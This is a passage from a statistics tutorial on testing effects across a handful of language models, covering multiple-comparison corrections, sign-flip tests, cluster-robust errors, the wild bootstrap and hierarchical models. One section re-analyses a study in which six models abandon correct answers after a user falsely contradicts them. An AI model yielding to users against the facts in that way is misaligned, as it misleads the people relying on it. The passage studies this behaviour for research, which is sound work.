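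With three models, running uncorrected pairwise tests after a significant omnibus test does work, as Goeman and Solari (2020) explain in *Comparing three groups*. If any two of the three pairwise equalities hold, the third must hold too. Once the omnibus test has ruled out that all three models are equal, at most one equality can still be true, and a single true null hypothesis needs no correction.

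One example is a small trial of a placebo and two doses of a drug, in which the pairwise p-values are 0.027, 0.037 and less than 0.001. ANOVA with a standard Tukey correction finds only one significant pair, while the two-step procedure correctly identifies all three as significant. *A note on the power of Fisher's least significant difference procedure* confirms that the two-step procedure works only when there are exactly three groups.

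For larger numbers of models, Hayter's method follows a significant omnibus test with a slightly relaxed Tukey test, which uses the cutoff for one group fewer. With six models, a gap must exceed 2.73 standard errors instead of 2.85. MRC CBU's *More on the Hayter-Fisher multiple comparison test*, a guide from a Cambridge brain research unit, notes that this method needs the omnibus result to control the error rate, whereas Tukey's test does not. Holm and Bonferroni don't need it either, so requiring a significant omnibus test before them adds no protection and can miss a difference they would have found. A researcher who wants to know only whether the models differ at all can report the omnibus test alone.

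### Corrections for strongly correlated comparisons

Comparisons between models are correlated because they share models and scenarios. The Bonferroni correction remains valid but is stricter than necessary. For the evalstats package, Arawjo simulated ten corrections with 3 to 20 conditions and chose two as defaults for p-values.

One default is a method by Romano and Wolf. It resamples whole items, which preserves the correlations between comparisons, and shifts the results so that no true differences remain. It then records the largest test statistic in each resample to estimate how large this maximum can get by chance. Comparisons whose observed statistics exceed the 95th percentile of these maxima are significant. The method removes them and repeats the procedure on the rest.

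The other default is Shaffer's refinement of Holm, which extends the logic of the three-group case. If any two of six models differ, at most ten of the 15 pairwise equalities can be true, which happens when one model differs from five equal ones. Shaffer's cutoff for the second-smallest p-value is therefore 0.05/10 = 0.005, compared with Holm's 0.05/14 = 0.0036.

Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure for 30 or more items and Shaffer's procedure for fewer. Arawjo also recommends Shaffer's procedure when any condition has fewer than five observations of its rarer outcome, which will often happen when decline rates are near zero. On real benchmark data with only ten items, Romano–Wolf's family-wise error rate was 7.8%.

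But the gains in power are small. Arawjo measures power as the chance that the best condition differs significantly from every other. On simulated yes-or-no data, power was 21.0% with Bonferroni, 21.9% with Holm, and 22.8% with both Shaffer and Romano–Wolf. On real data, it was slightly higher with Shaffer (15.1%) than with Romano–Wolf (14.3%). The only poor choice was the Friedman–Nemenyi test, common in older machine-learning papers, which had a power of 7.8% on the simulated data and practically no false positives.

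Small differences between procedures can still decide individual pairs. The counts below follow from the published MMLU-Pro gaps and p-values.

| Procedure | Significant pairs, paired tests | Significant pairs, mixed model |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5 | 5 |
| Bonferroni | 3 | 2 |
| Holm | 3 | 3 |
| Tukey | Needs a common standard error | 3 |
| Tukey with Hayter's cutoff | Needs a common standard error | 4 |
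| Shaffer | 3 | 4 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 5 | 5 |

With family-wise control, the number of significant pairs ranges from two to four, depending on the procedure. Researchers who try every procedure and report the most favourable one lose the guarantee that each provides, so they have to choose one before seeing the results.

For confidence intervals that should all be correct at once, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction. With 15 intervals, it gives each a confidence level of 0.95^(1/15), or 99.66%. The correction doesn't fix intervals that were too narrow to begin with. In a test with eight prompts, 28 comparisons and 20 items, at least one Šidák-corrected bootstrap interval missed the true difference in about 90% of draws. With Bonett–Price intervals, this happened in 0.6% of draws, but power was very low. They ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws with 20 items, compared with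 97% with 80 items.

### Which tests belong to the family

These corrections all depend on the number of tests, and researchers disagree about which tests to count. Chandrahas corrects for all 36 pairs even though the table shows only the eight pairs of neighbours, arguing that the family includes every comparison performed, reported or not. This seems right for a ranking, because nobody knows which models will be neighbours until the models are scored.

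Some statisticians recommend controlling the error rate of each comparison separately, without correcting for the number of comparisons. Cribbie and Keselman list several of them, along with critics who object that the chance of at least one error then grows with the number of comparisons. Separate control is defensible when the researcher chose each comparison in advance and each answers its own question, but it is hard to defend for a table of 15 gaps between models, where readers will naturally look for the largest.

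A researcher can often make the family of tests smaller by deciding which comparisons matter. Comparing five models with one baseline takes five tests, while comparing all six with each other takes 15. Goeman and Solari distinguish primary hypotheses, which are central to the research question, from secondary ones, which matter only if a primary one succeeds. They stress that researchers must make this choice before seeing the data and should base it on the subject matter. A researcher measuring five behaviours might declare the decline rate primary and the other four secondary. The researcher could also treat each behaviour as a separate family, but the chance of a false positive somewhere in the study can then reach 25%.

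*The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a good example of a declared family, listing nine contrasts between prompts for Spanish–Chinese translation and adjusting all nine with Holm. Five remain significant, with adjusted p-values from 0.0045 to 0.0195. But the 12 paired observations behind each of these five come from only four articles, each translated with prompts in three languages. If the articles are the unit of inference, the same two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.125, even before correction.

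Undeclared choices are harder to handle. In an example from Arawjo, a grid of eight models and five prompts gives 40 combinations and 780 pairs. If nothing differed, we would expect 39 false positives at the 5% level. The researcher who ran the grid at least knows how many comparisons it involves. Someone who tries five wordings and two ways of coding a decline, and reports the version with the clearest result, has chosen among ten analyses but appears to have done one. If the ten were independent and no effect were real, the chance of at least one significant result would be 40%.

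*Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) describes a published study of 2,000 people which reported that very attractive parents have more daughters, with a p-value of 0.015. The data allowed five ways of dividing a five-point attractiveness scale and four ways of combining three survey waves, giving 20 possible comparisons. After correction for 20 tests, the result is no longer statistically significant. For model experiments, the best protection is to fix the wordings, coding rules and main outcome in advance, or to report every version.

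### Partial pooling instead of correction

Gelman and colleagues argue that multiple-comparison corrections usually address the wrong problem. Two groups are almost never exactly equal, so the errors that matter are claims with the wrong sign or an exaggerated size. They recommend partial pooling instead, which pulls each estimate towards the average across groups by an amount estimated from the data. This shrinks the gaps between estimates more than it shrinks their uncertainty, so fewer comparisons reach significance.

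In a simulation of eight schools, the true effects varied little compared with the standard errors. Uncorrected tests found at least one significant difference in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of all the significant differences had the right sign. With partial pooling, the figures were 5% and 89%. Pooling can therefore serve as a correction, but the simulation doesn't show that it works better than corrected tests, because it included none.

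Pooling hardly changes the estimates when true differences are large. Gelman and colleagues found more differences between US states' test scores with pooling than with a false discovery rate correction, partly because they used a looser threshold. They accepted a difference when at least 95% of its simulated values had the same sign, which corresponds to a two-sided test at the 10% level.

They also concede that a classical correction "may not be such a bad idea" in the study of attractive parents, where the true differences are close to zero. Pooling only adjusts for comparisons that are in the model, not for analyses that a researcher tried and dropped.

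Pooling also has to apply to the effects being tested. *Generics in science communication* (2026), which compares laypeople, scientists and language models, omits a correction because its analysis has random effects for participants and for the conclusions they judged. Those random effects shrink the estimates for individual participants and conclusions, but not the differences between the three groups, which would need their own random effect. The mixed model for MMLU-Pro likewise pools questions but treats the six language models as fixed effects, so its comparisons between them still need correcting.

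With only six models, it is very uncertain how much to pool. In Gelman and colleagues' formula, pooling multiplies the z-score of a gap (the gap divided by its standard error) by 1/√(1 + V_error/V_model). In the constructed example, A2's change exceeds D's by 14 points, or 3.3 standard errors. With V_error at 9 and V_model at 17.4, pooling reduces this z-score to 2.7. But V_model is estimated from only six changes, and its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 150. The z-score would be 1.2 at the lower end, far from significant, and 3.2 at the upper end, almost as high as without pooling.

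## Test an effect with each model counted once

To claim that the second condition makes language models in general decline more often, a researcher needs a test that counts each model once. The researcher calculates the change in each model's decline rate, then tests whether the mean of these few numbers differs from zero. Collecting more responses per model only makes each number less noisy.

In the constructed example, the six changes of 9, 12, 4, 1, 6 and −2 points have a mean of 5, a standard deviation of 5.1 and a standard error of 2.1. The ratio of the mean to its standard error is

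t = 5/2.10 = 2.38

Six values give five degrees of freedom, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.57 instead of 1.96. The interval runs from −0.4 to 10.4 points, and the p-value is about 0.06.

| Analysis (constructed data) | Units | Mean change | Result | p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All responses pooled | 7,200 | 5.0 | z = 4.8 | 0.000002 | 2.9 to 7.1 |
| t-test on models | 6 | 5.0 | t = 2.38 | 0.06 | −0.4 to 10.4 |
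| Sign flips on models | 6 | 5.0 | 6 of 64 patterns | 0.094 | |
| t-test on developers | 4 | 4.25 | t = 1.60 | 0.21 | −4.2 to 12.7 |
| Sign flips on developers | 4 | 4.25 | 4 of 16 patterns | 0.25 | |

The two rows for developers average sibling models first because those models share a lineage. The average changes are 10.5 points for developer A, 2.5 for B, 6 for C and −2 for D.

None of the four smaller analyses shows that the effect is absent. An average rise of 10 points would fit the data about as well as no rise. The intervals also exclude any error from scenarios that affect all models in the same way.

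### Flipping signs

The t-test assumes that the models' changes follow a normal distribution, which nobody can check with six values. A sign-flip test makes the weaker assumption that the changes are spread symmetrically around the average effect. If that average is zero, each model's change was as likely to have the opposite sign, so six models have 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns of signs.

The six changes add up to 30, with only the change of size 2 negative. The sum would be 34 if all six were positive and 32 if only the change of size 1 were negative. Reversing every sign in these three patterns gives −30, −34 and −32. No other sign pattern gives a sum at least 30 from zero, so 6 of the 64 patterns are at least as extreme as the data, and p = 6/64 = 0.094.

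Researchers can also use the same test with prompts as the units instead of models. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) averages over the models to get one difference between language models and humans for each prompt, then tries 20,000 random sign patterns on those differences. This supports a claim about new prompts, but not about new models.

A single extreme model affects the two tests differently. If A2's change were 30 points instead of 12, the mean change would rise from 5 to 8 points, but the t-test's p-value would rise from 0.06 to 0.15 because the standard deviation would more than double. The sign-flip test's p-value would stay at 0.094. If significance drops after a researcher adds a strongly affected model, they should look at the individual changes before concluding that the effect is weaker.

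### The smallest possible p-value and the power of six models

With M models, the sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 2/2^M. Even if all the models change in the same direction, the observed pattern of signs and its mirror image are equally extreme, and they are two of the 2^M possible patterns. With five models the minimum is 0.0625, so the test can't reach the 5% threshold.

With six models, the smallest possible p-value is 0.031 and the next is 0.0625, so the test is significant at 5% only if all six changes have the same sign, whatever their size. In the constructed example, D's drop of 2 points makes the result non-significant, even though D's standard error is 3 points. If D had risen by 2 points instead, the p-value would have been 0.031.

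The equivalent test for comparing two groups of models is the one described earlier for published weights. With three models against three, it can't give a p-value below 0.10. Six models can be split two against four in 15 ways, so the minimum p-value for that split is 1/15, or 0.067. No split of six models can reach significance with this test. A t-test can reach significance with six models, but only because it assumes a normal distribution.

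| Models | Smallest p, sign flips | Smallest p, two equal groups | Effect with 80% power in a t-test, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.33 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | No equal split | 1.7 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.10 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.029 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 1.0 |

The last column is for a one-sample t-test at the 5% level, in units of the standard deviation of the models' measured changes. That standard deviation is 5.1 points in the constructed example, so a test with six models reaches 80% power only if the true average change is at least about 7 points. If the true average change is 5 points, the test detects it about half the time.

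Even with unlimited scenarios, the change needed for 80% power would still be 6 points.

The sign-flip test has less power than the t-test. If the changes are normally distributed with a true average of 1.4 standard deviations, each model has a 92% chance of changing in the right direction. All six do so, and the sign-flip test finds the effect, in 0.92⁶ = 60% of studies. The t-test finds it in 78%. The sign-flip test needs a true average of 1.8 standard deviations to reach 80% power.

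### Cluster-robust standard errors

Many researchers prefer to keep all the responses in one regression and correct its standard errors. Cluster-robust standard errors work like Miller's clustered formula, with the regression's residuals in place of the differences between two models. They assume only that clusters are independent of each other.

In a balanced experiment like the constructed one, where every model gives the same number of responses in each condition, the cluster-robust standard error equals that of the t-test on the six changes, 2.10 points. The regression on 7,200 responses provides no more information about models in general than the six changes do.

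Using the wrong reference distribution is a common source of false positives. The ratio of 2.38 has p = 0.017 under a normal distribution but p = 0.06 under a t distribution with five degrees of freedom. In a balanced design with no real effect, using the normal distribution at the nominal 5% level would produce a false positive 11% of the time. MacKinnon (2025), in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, calls using the normal distribution "a really bad idea" and gives the usual degrees of freedom as the number of clusters minus one.

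A t distribution may not be enough when the data are unbalanced. A regression is fitted to the data, so its residuals are smaller than the true errors, especially in clusters that strongly influence the estimate. If only one of six models has published weights, the regression fits that model's decline rate exactly. The model's residuals then add up to zero, so it contributes nothing to the standard error. The standard error therefore doesn't account for the possibility that the model is unusual for some reason other than its published weights.

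Cameron and Miller (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that this "few clusters" problem can also occur when there are many clusters. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference*, consider the default standard errors fairly reliable with about 50 balanced clusters, but not if a few clusters are much larger than the rest or only a few receive the treatment. For experiments on language models, Lin considers fewer than roughly 20 clusters risky.

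### Checking the figure of 8% to 12%

Didenko and colleagues warn that nominal 5% tests on 11 to 20 models have false positive rates of 8% to 12%. They do not derive these figures, though the passage cites Cameron and Miller's *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (2015).

In a balanced design with normally distributed effects, comparing the ratio of the estimated effect to its standard error with a normal distribution gives 7.8% false positives with 11 models and 6.5% with 20. With the correct t distribution, the rate is exactly 5% for any number of models. The number of models alone therefore doesn't explain false positive rates of 8% to 12%.

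Unbalanced data can push the rate that high or higher. MacKinnon re-analysed a study of 627 students in 12 economics classes, four of which received visits from successful women who had majored in economics. The outcome was whether a student later took another economics course. MacKinnon tested how often each method gives a false positive by simulating outcomes with no effect and by adding a made-up treatment to the real data.

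| Method | p for the real treatment | False positives, no correlation within classes | False positives, correlation of 0.25 | False positives, made-up treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default cluster-robust, t distribution | 0.021 | 12.1% | 10.1% | 18.7% |
| Jackknife, t distribution | 0.055 | 4.4% | 2.4% | 9.3% |
| Jackknife with Hansen's corrections | 0.050 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap, newer version | 0.040 | 6.3% | 5.2% | 6.1% |

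The default method gives 10% to 19% false positives here, even with a t distribution. A false positive rate of 8% to 12% is therefore plausible for an unbalanced regression with a dozen clusters, but it doesn't apply to all panels of that size. A researcher who gives 11 models the same scenarios in both conditions and runs a t-test on the 11 changes avoids this inflation.

The jackknife in the table leaves out one cluster at a time and estimates uncertainty from how much the resulting estimates vary. Leaving out each of the six models in turn gives mean changes of 4.2, 3.6, 5.2, 5.8, 4.8 and 6.4 points. Their squared deviations from 5 add up to 5.28, and multiplying by 5/6 gives a variance of 4.4, so the standard error is again 2.10.

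The jackknife differs from the default only when the data are unbalanced, and then its standard errors are larger. Lin recommends another correction, CR2, but MacKinnon reports that the jackknife usually does better in simulations. Hansen's corrections go further by adjusting the standard error and the degrees of freedom separately for each coefficient.

### The wild cluster bootstrap

The wild cluster bootstrap extends sign flipping to regressions. The analyst fits the regression with the effect of interest set to zero, then randomly picks +1 or −1 for each cluster and multiplies all of that cluster's residuals by it. The analyst adds the resulting residuals to the fitted values to create an artificial data set and estimates the effect again. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of artificial data sets in which the estimated effect is at least as large as in the real data.

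In the constructed experiment, if the regression gives each model its own baseline, multiplying a model's residuals by −1 reverses the sign of that model's change. The bootstrap then reproduces the sign-flip test and gives the same p-value, 0.094.

The method became popular after simulations suggested that it worked with as few as five clusters, although the theory behind it assumed a large number. Canay, Santos and Shaikh, in *The Wild Bootstrap with a “Small” Number of “Large” Clusters*, worked out when it is valid with a small, fixed number of clusters that each contain many observations. Their main conditions are:

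- The clusters are independent and not drastically different in size.
- The explanatory variables vary in the same way within every cluster, apart from their scale.
- The residuals come from a regression with the effect set to zero, and the weights are +1 and −1 with equal probability.
- The true effect is the same in every cluster.

Under these conditions, a test based on the raw size of the effect has at most the nominal rate of false positives. If the test divides the effect by its standard error, as most software does, the rate can exceed the nominal one by up to 1/2^(q − 1), where q is the number of clusters. That is 3.1 percentage points for six clusters and 0.8 for eight.

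Canay and colleagues simulated tests at a nominal 10% level with five to eight clusters. The raw version had a false positive rate of 6% to 10% when the conditions held. The rate rose to 13% to 18% when the explanatory variables varied differently between clusters, and reached 39% when the regression also lacked a separate baseline for each cluster.

An experiment that gives every model both conditions on the same scenarios easily meets the requirement that explanatory variables vary within each model. Comparing models with and without published weights violates it, because each model falls in only one group.

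The last condition, an identical effect in every cluster, is hard to accept for language models. In the constructed example, the changes range from −2 to +12 points. If the effect varies, sign flipping needs a different assumption about how models differ, namely that their true changes are independent draws from a distribution symmetric around its mean. This assumption is plausible enough for a rough test.

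With fewer than eleven clusters, the usual cluster bootstraps often perform poorly, and the p-value may not be a single number. The standard formula counts only artificial effects strictly larger than the real one. In the constructed example, this excludes the tie at 30 and gives 4/64 = 0.0625 instead of 0.094. If all six changes had been positive, the formula would give a p-value of zero, which data from only six models can't justify. To avoid this, the count has to include the observed pattern and its mirror image.

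Experts disagree about what to do with so few clusters. For 12 or fewer, MacKinnon recommends Matthew Webb's weights, which have six possible values instead of two, so six clusters have 6⁶ = 46,656 patterns instead of 64. Canay and colleagues caution that their result doesn't extend to such weights. For a balanced comparison, plain sign flips seem preferable because the extra patterns give finer p-values without adding evidence about models.

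The choice of method matters less when there are more clusters. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) has 22 clusters of responses, one for each task, and reports a p-value of 0.0002 with ordinary cluster-robust errors and 0.0018 with the wild bootstrap. Both values lead to the same conclusion.

When the conditions look implausible, Canay and colleagues recommend methods that start from a separate estimate for each cluster, as the test on six changes does. That test is also easier to explain, and readers can repeat it with a calculator.

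Models can also be grouped into larger clusters, such as by developer. MacKinnon suggests using the coarser grouping if it gives a noticeably larger standard error. In the constructed example, clustering by developer raises the standard error of the 5-point change from 2.10 to 2.69, and the p-value rises to 0.16. This comparison is unreliable with only four developers, but it is a reason to report the developer-level result alongside the model-level one.

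### Re-analysing a study of sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, had six models classify each of 200 hotel reviews as genuine or fabricated. In one condition, the model answered once. In another, the user then claimed the answer was wrong and asked the model to reconsider. The main outcome is "truth-bias", the share of reviews that a model classifies as genuine.

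| Model | Truth-bias, single answer | Truth-bias after contradiction | Change in points | Odds multiplied by | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 50.5% | 61.5% | +11 | 1.6 | 18.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 96.5% | +4 | 2.2 | 13.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.5% | 42.5% | +12 | 1.7 | 14.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64.5% | 78.5% | +14 | 2.0 | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 68.0% | 79.0% | +11 | 1.8 | 19.5% |
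| DeepSeek V3 | 52.5% | 67.5% | +15 | 1.9 | 27.5% |

Jittham pools the 1,200 judgments per condition and reports a mean rise of 12.8 points with z = 5.72. The six published changes average 11.2 points, so the reported mean is too high. Repeating the pooled test with the published rates gives z = 5.7, so the reported test statistic is about right.

Jittham also cites a consistent direction in five of the six models as evidence. In fact, all six models showed a rise, and five of the rises were significant on their own. With so few models, counting the sixth rise lowers the p-value from 0.22 to 0.031 in a test that uses only the directions.

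A t-test on the six changes, one per model, gives t = 7.1 and p = 0.0009, with an interval from 7 to 15 points. Averaging each laboratory's two models, so that each laboratory counts once, gives 7.5 points for OpenAI and 13 each for Anthropic and DeepSeek. The effect is still significant at the 5% level with these three numbers (t = 6.1, p = 0.03), but the interval widens to between 3 and 19 points.

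Jittham's study and the constructed example have similar pooled z values (5.7 and 4.8) but different model-level p-values (0.0009 and 0.06). The pooled test depends on the average change and the number of responses. It doesn't account for whether the models changed by similar amounts, as they did in Jittham's study but not in the constructed example.

All six models judged the same 200 reviews, so the t-test may miss some error they share. Each model's change has a standard error of roughly 3.5 points, judging by how often the models changed their answers. If the models shared all of this error, the standard error of the mean would rise from 1.6 to 3.8 points, which is still only about a third of the effect. The claim still covers only one task and one way of contradicting the model.

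The average effect is clear on either scale, but which models appear most affected depends on the scale. GPT-4.1 has the largest change in odds but the smallest change in points. Jittham attributes the small change in points to the model's starting level of 92.5%, which left little room to rise.

The published figures for GPT-4.1 also appear inconsistent, which statistics can't fix. The model called 15 of the 200 reviews deceptive when it answered once, and it reportedly changed 31 answers after contradiction. At most 15 of those changes could have been from deceptive to truthful, so its truth-bias should have fallen, but it rose by 8 reviews. The figures are possible only if GPT-4.1 first called at most 176 reviews truthful in the contradiction test, compared with 185 when it answered once, even though the prompt was the same and the temperature was zero.

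Truth-bias is also an odd measure of sycophancy. The user contradicts every answer, so a completely sycophantic GPT-4.1 would reverse all of them, and its truth-bias would drop from 92.5% to 7.5%. A rise in truth-bias means only that models reverse more "deceptive" answers than "truthful" ones.

Jittham also tried a neutral "Are you sure?", so a more direct test compares how often models changed their answer after contradiction with how often they did after that question. Contradiction produced more changes in every model, by 11.5 to 23 percentage points. The mean difference is 17.7 points, with t = 9.9 and p = 0.0002. If the published rates are correct, this is better evidence than the headline result that models give in to users.

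The study provides much less evidence about kinds of models. It includes one "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering, and one non-reasoning model from each laboratory. Jittham's pooled tests of the two classes under contradiction give p-values of 0.156 and 0.047, on either side of the usual threshold. The reasoning model abandoned correct answers 5 points more often than the other model at OpenAI, but 9.5 points less often at Anthropic and 8 points less often at DeepSeek. A t-test on these three differences gives p = 0.46, and a sign-flip test on three pairs can't give a p-value below 0.25, whatever the data.

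### Correlations across models

Researchers often ask whether one property of models predicts another, such as whether more capable models are more sycophantic. Each model then counts as one data point, however many responses it gave. Jittham correlated the models' initial truth-bias with how often they abandoned correct answers and found r = −0.16 (p = 0.77).

The usual test converts a correlation between n points into

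t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

and compares it with a t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For six models, |t| must exceed 2.78, which means that the correlation must be above 0.81 or below −0.81. Any correlation that passes this test is likely to be an exaggeration. If the true value is 0.5, a significant estimate in the right direction overstates it by at least 60%.

A confidence interval shows the uncertainty more clearly. Fisher's method converts a correlation r to ½ × ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models, or 0.58 for six. A correlation of 0.7 converts to 0.87, with 95% limits of 0.87 ± 1.13. Converting these limits back gives an interval from −0.26 to 0.96, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a nearly perfect positive one.

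The interval for Jittham's correlation runs from −0.86 to 0.75. Jittham reports almost the same range and rightly calls the result inconclusive. A single model can determine the sign of such a correlation. Without GPT-4.1, the correlation across the other five models is +0.54.

Jittham calculates that detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power requires about 29 models, but suggests that future studies use at least 15 to 20. By Fisher's method, a study would have about 48% power with 15 models and about 62% with 20. Few experiments include 29 models, and even fewer include 29 unrelated ones.

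In the constructed example, models with low decline rates in the first condition tended to rise the most (r = −0.56), but the interval runs from −0.94 to 0.46, so the pattern may be chance. Measurement error also makes a correlation between starting level and change more negative. If a model's first measured decline rate is too low by chance, the model appears both to start lower and to rise more. Measuring the starting level on half of the scenarios and the change on the other half removes most of this artificial correlation, but still leaves only six data points.

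## Fit a hierarchical model to a few models

The t-test on six changes reduces each model to one number. A hierarchical model, also known as a multilevel or mixed-effects model, keeps all 7,200 responses in one regression and estimates how much results vary at each level. In a balanced experiment, its estimate of the average change is essentially the same as the t-test's. But it also handles missing or unequal data, improves the estimates for individual models and predicts the result for another model. Those estimates and predictions depend heavily on the between-model standard deviation, which is hard to estimate from six models.

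### A model for accept-or-decline data

Let p be the probability that model m declines scenario s in wording k, and let x be 0 in the first condition and 1 in the second. A multilevel logistic model for the constructed experiment is

log[p/(1 − p)] = α + u_m + v_s + w_sk + r_ms + x × (β + a_m + b_s + c_ms)

The left side is the log-odds of declining. Log-odds can take any value, so the regression can add up effects without predicting a probability below 0 or above 1. The terms outside the brackets describe the first condition:

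- α is the log-odds of declining for an average model on an average scenario.
- u_m is how much more or less model m declines than the average model.
- v_s is how much more or less off-putting scenario s is for all models.
- w_sk is the effect of wording k within scenario s.
- r_ms is model m's particular reaction to scenario s.

The terms in brackets split the change between conditions into the same four parts as D_ms earlier, but in log-odds, with β as the average change. The effects a_m are the model-by-condition interaction. A fuller version would also let the change vary between wordings. Seeds need no term because p already describes the chance variation between runs.

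α and β are fixed effects. Every other term is a random effect with a normal distribution, a mean of zero and a standard deviation to be estimated. There are seven such standard deviations. Those for u_m and a_m each depend on only six values, while those for v_s and b_s depend on 40. One could also estimate whether models with a low baseline change more, but the earlier interval for that correlation ran from −0.94 to 0.46, so six models can't support this extra term.

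The regression's β is in log-odds. On that scale, A2's rise from 18% to 30% is 0.67, and D's fall from 22% to 20% is −0.12. The six changes average 0.26, which multiplies the odds of declining by 1.3, and a t-test on them gives p = 0.08, compared with 0.06 for percentage points. β would be somewhat larger than 0.26 because it describes the change on a given scenario, not the change in a rate averaged over many scenarios. If the scenarios' baselines had a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, β would be about 0.35. An analyst should therefore convert β into an average change in percentage points before comparing it with the raw rates.

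In percentage points, the main steps are simple enough to do by hand.

### Leaving out the model-by-condition effect

Many analyses give each model its own baseline, u_m, but leave out a_m. They then assume that the condition changes every model equally, and that the observed changes differ only because of measurement error. Each change in the example has an error variance of 9, so the standard error of the average would be

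√(9/6) = 1.22

and the 95% interval would run from 2.6 to 7.4 points, with a p-value of about 0.00005. With a_m in the model, the variance of each change is 9 + 17.4, and the standard error is √(26.4/6) = 2.10, as in the t-test. If the six true changes were equal, measurement error would produce a spread as wide as the observed one only about 1% of the time, so the assumption behind the smaller standard error is hard to defend.

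*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* uses a separate baseline for each of its six models but a single condition effect for all of them, and its data clearly conflict with the assumption of a common effect. One task was to copy a supplied word. When the experimenters spread the subtasks of each trial over several turns of conversation instead of giving them all at once, copying errors fell from 63.2% to 10.4% in Gemma 3 12B but rose from 0% to 14.6% in Gemma 3 27B. Five of the six models improved. A test that uses only the direction of each change gives p = 0.22, whereas the published analysis reports z = −10.9. The sizes of the improvements may justify a stronger conclusion than p = 0.22, but not one as strong as z = −10.9.

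### Partial pooling by hand

A2 has the largest measured change, +12 points. Part of this is probably luck, since measurement error is more likely to have raised the largest of six values than to have lowered it. Partial pooling corrects for this by moving each change towards the average:

pooled change = mean + [V_model/(V_model + V_error)] × (change − mean)

The factor in square brackets is 17.4/26.4, or 66%, so each change keeps about two thirds of its distance from the mean.

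| Model (constructed data) | Measured change | Distance from mean | Pooled change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | +9 | +4 | +7.6 |
| A2 | +12 | +7 | +9.6 |
| B1 | +4 | −1 | +4.3 |
| B2 | +1 | −4 | +2.4 |
| C | +6 | +1 | +5.7 |
| D | −2 | −7 | +0.4 |

If the models did not differ, V_model would be zero and every model's estimate would be the average of 5 points. If the measurements had no error, each estimate would equal the measured change. The factor estimated from the data lies between these extremes. Running more scenarios would reduce V_error and move the estimates closer to the measured changes.

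Pooling reduces the standard error of a single model's change from 3 points to about 2.5. The smaller figure holds on average over models like these six, but it can be wrong for a particular one. If A2 were the only model with a special refusal filter, pulling its estimate towards the other five would add bias. D's pooled change is positive even though D declined less often in the second condition. A table of pooled estimates should also show the measured values, so that readers can see when an estimate's sign comes from the other models.

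The pooled changes also probably vary less than the true ones. Their standard deviation is 3.4 points, while the estimated between-model standard deviation of the true changes is √17.4 = 4.2 points. The between-model estimate is therefore a better measure of how much models differ.

### How little six changes determine

The calculation so far treats V_model as known to be 17.4. For six normally distributed values, the sum of squared deviations (132 in the example) divided by the true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has 95% of its probability between 0.83 and 12.8. The 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation of measured changes is therefore √(132/12.8) = 3.2 points to √(132/0.83) = 12.6 points.

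Subtracting the error variance of 9 leaves a between-model standard deviation of 1.1 to 12.2 points. At the lower end, each change would keep 13% of its distance from the mean, and A2 would be at +5.9. At the upper end, each would keep 94%, and A2 would be at +11.6. So partial pooling with six models gives a reasonable middle value, but the data give little information about how far to pull each change toward the mean.

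The interval for the between-model standard deviation is wide because there are few models, and more responses would not fix that. With 30 models and the same spread of changes, the interval would be 2.8 to 6.2 points.

A prediction for a seventh model has to allow for both the spread and the uncertainty about the mean:

5 ± 2.57 × 5.14 × √(1 + 1/6)

The 95% prediction interval for the change that the same experiment would measure in one more model of this kind is about −9 to +19 points. The narrower interval, −0.4 to 10.4, is for the population mean, though readers often mistake it for a forecast for the next model.

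Published variance shares have the same weakness. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* attributes 36% of the variance in copying errors to differences between models, a figure described in its supplement as "indicative rather than precise". The chi-squared calculation, which ignores the error in each model's own rate, gives a rough interval of 18% to 77%.

*DEPART*, the multilingual study of seven models, concludes that model identity dominates performance on knowledge questions, where it accounts for 66.7% of the variance. By the same calculation, that share could be from 45% to 91%, so the model is a major source of variation even at the low end. On reasoning benchmarks, the interaction of benchmark and model has the largest share, at 46.3%. This estimate is probably more stable than the 66.7%, because it is based on many more combinations than the seven model effects.

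### Variance estimates of zero

Suppose the six changes had been 7, 8, 4, 3, 6 and 2 points. Their mean is again 5, but their variance is only 5.6, less than the 9 that measurement error alone should produce. Subtracting 9 gives −3.4, and because a variance can't be negative, software reports zero. It may also warn of a "singular fit", which means that at least one estimated variance is zero or that two random effects are perfectly correlated.

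The estimated between-model standard deviation can be zero even when the models react differently. In this variant of the example, the data are compatible with a true value of up to 5 points. If the true value were 3 points, 22% of studies with six models would produce an estimate of zero.

Estimating the variance as zero has the same effect as leaving out a_m. The regression gives every model the same pooled change of 5 points, with a standard error of 1.22. Removing the random effect because its variance "was zero" gives the same numbers but hides the problem. It is better to keep the term, report the warning and give an interval for the standard deviation.

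Mandujano Reyes encountered this problem in an early version of a simulation with grouped questions. The simulated data were weakly clustered, but the regression estimated both variances as zero and "silently" became an ordinary regression without clusters. The final version uses Miller's clustered formula instead.

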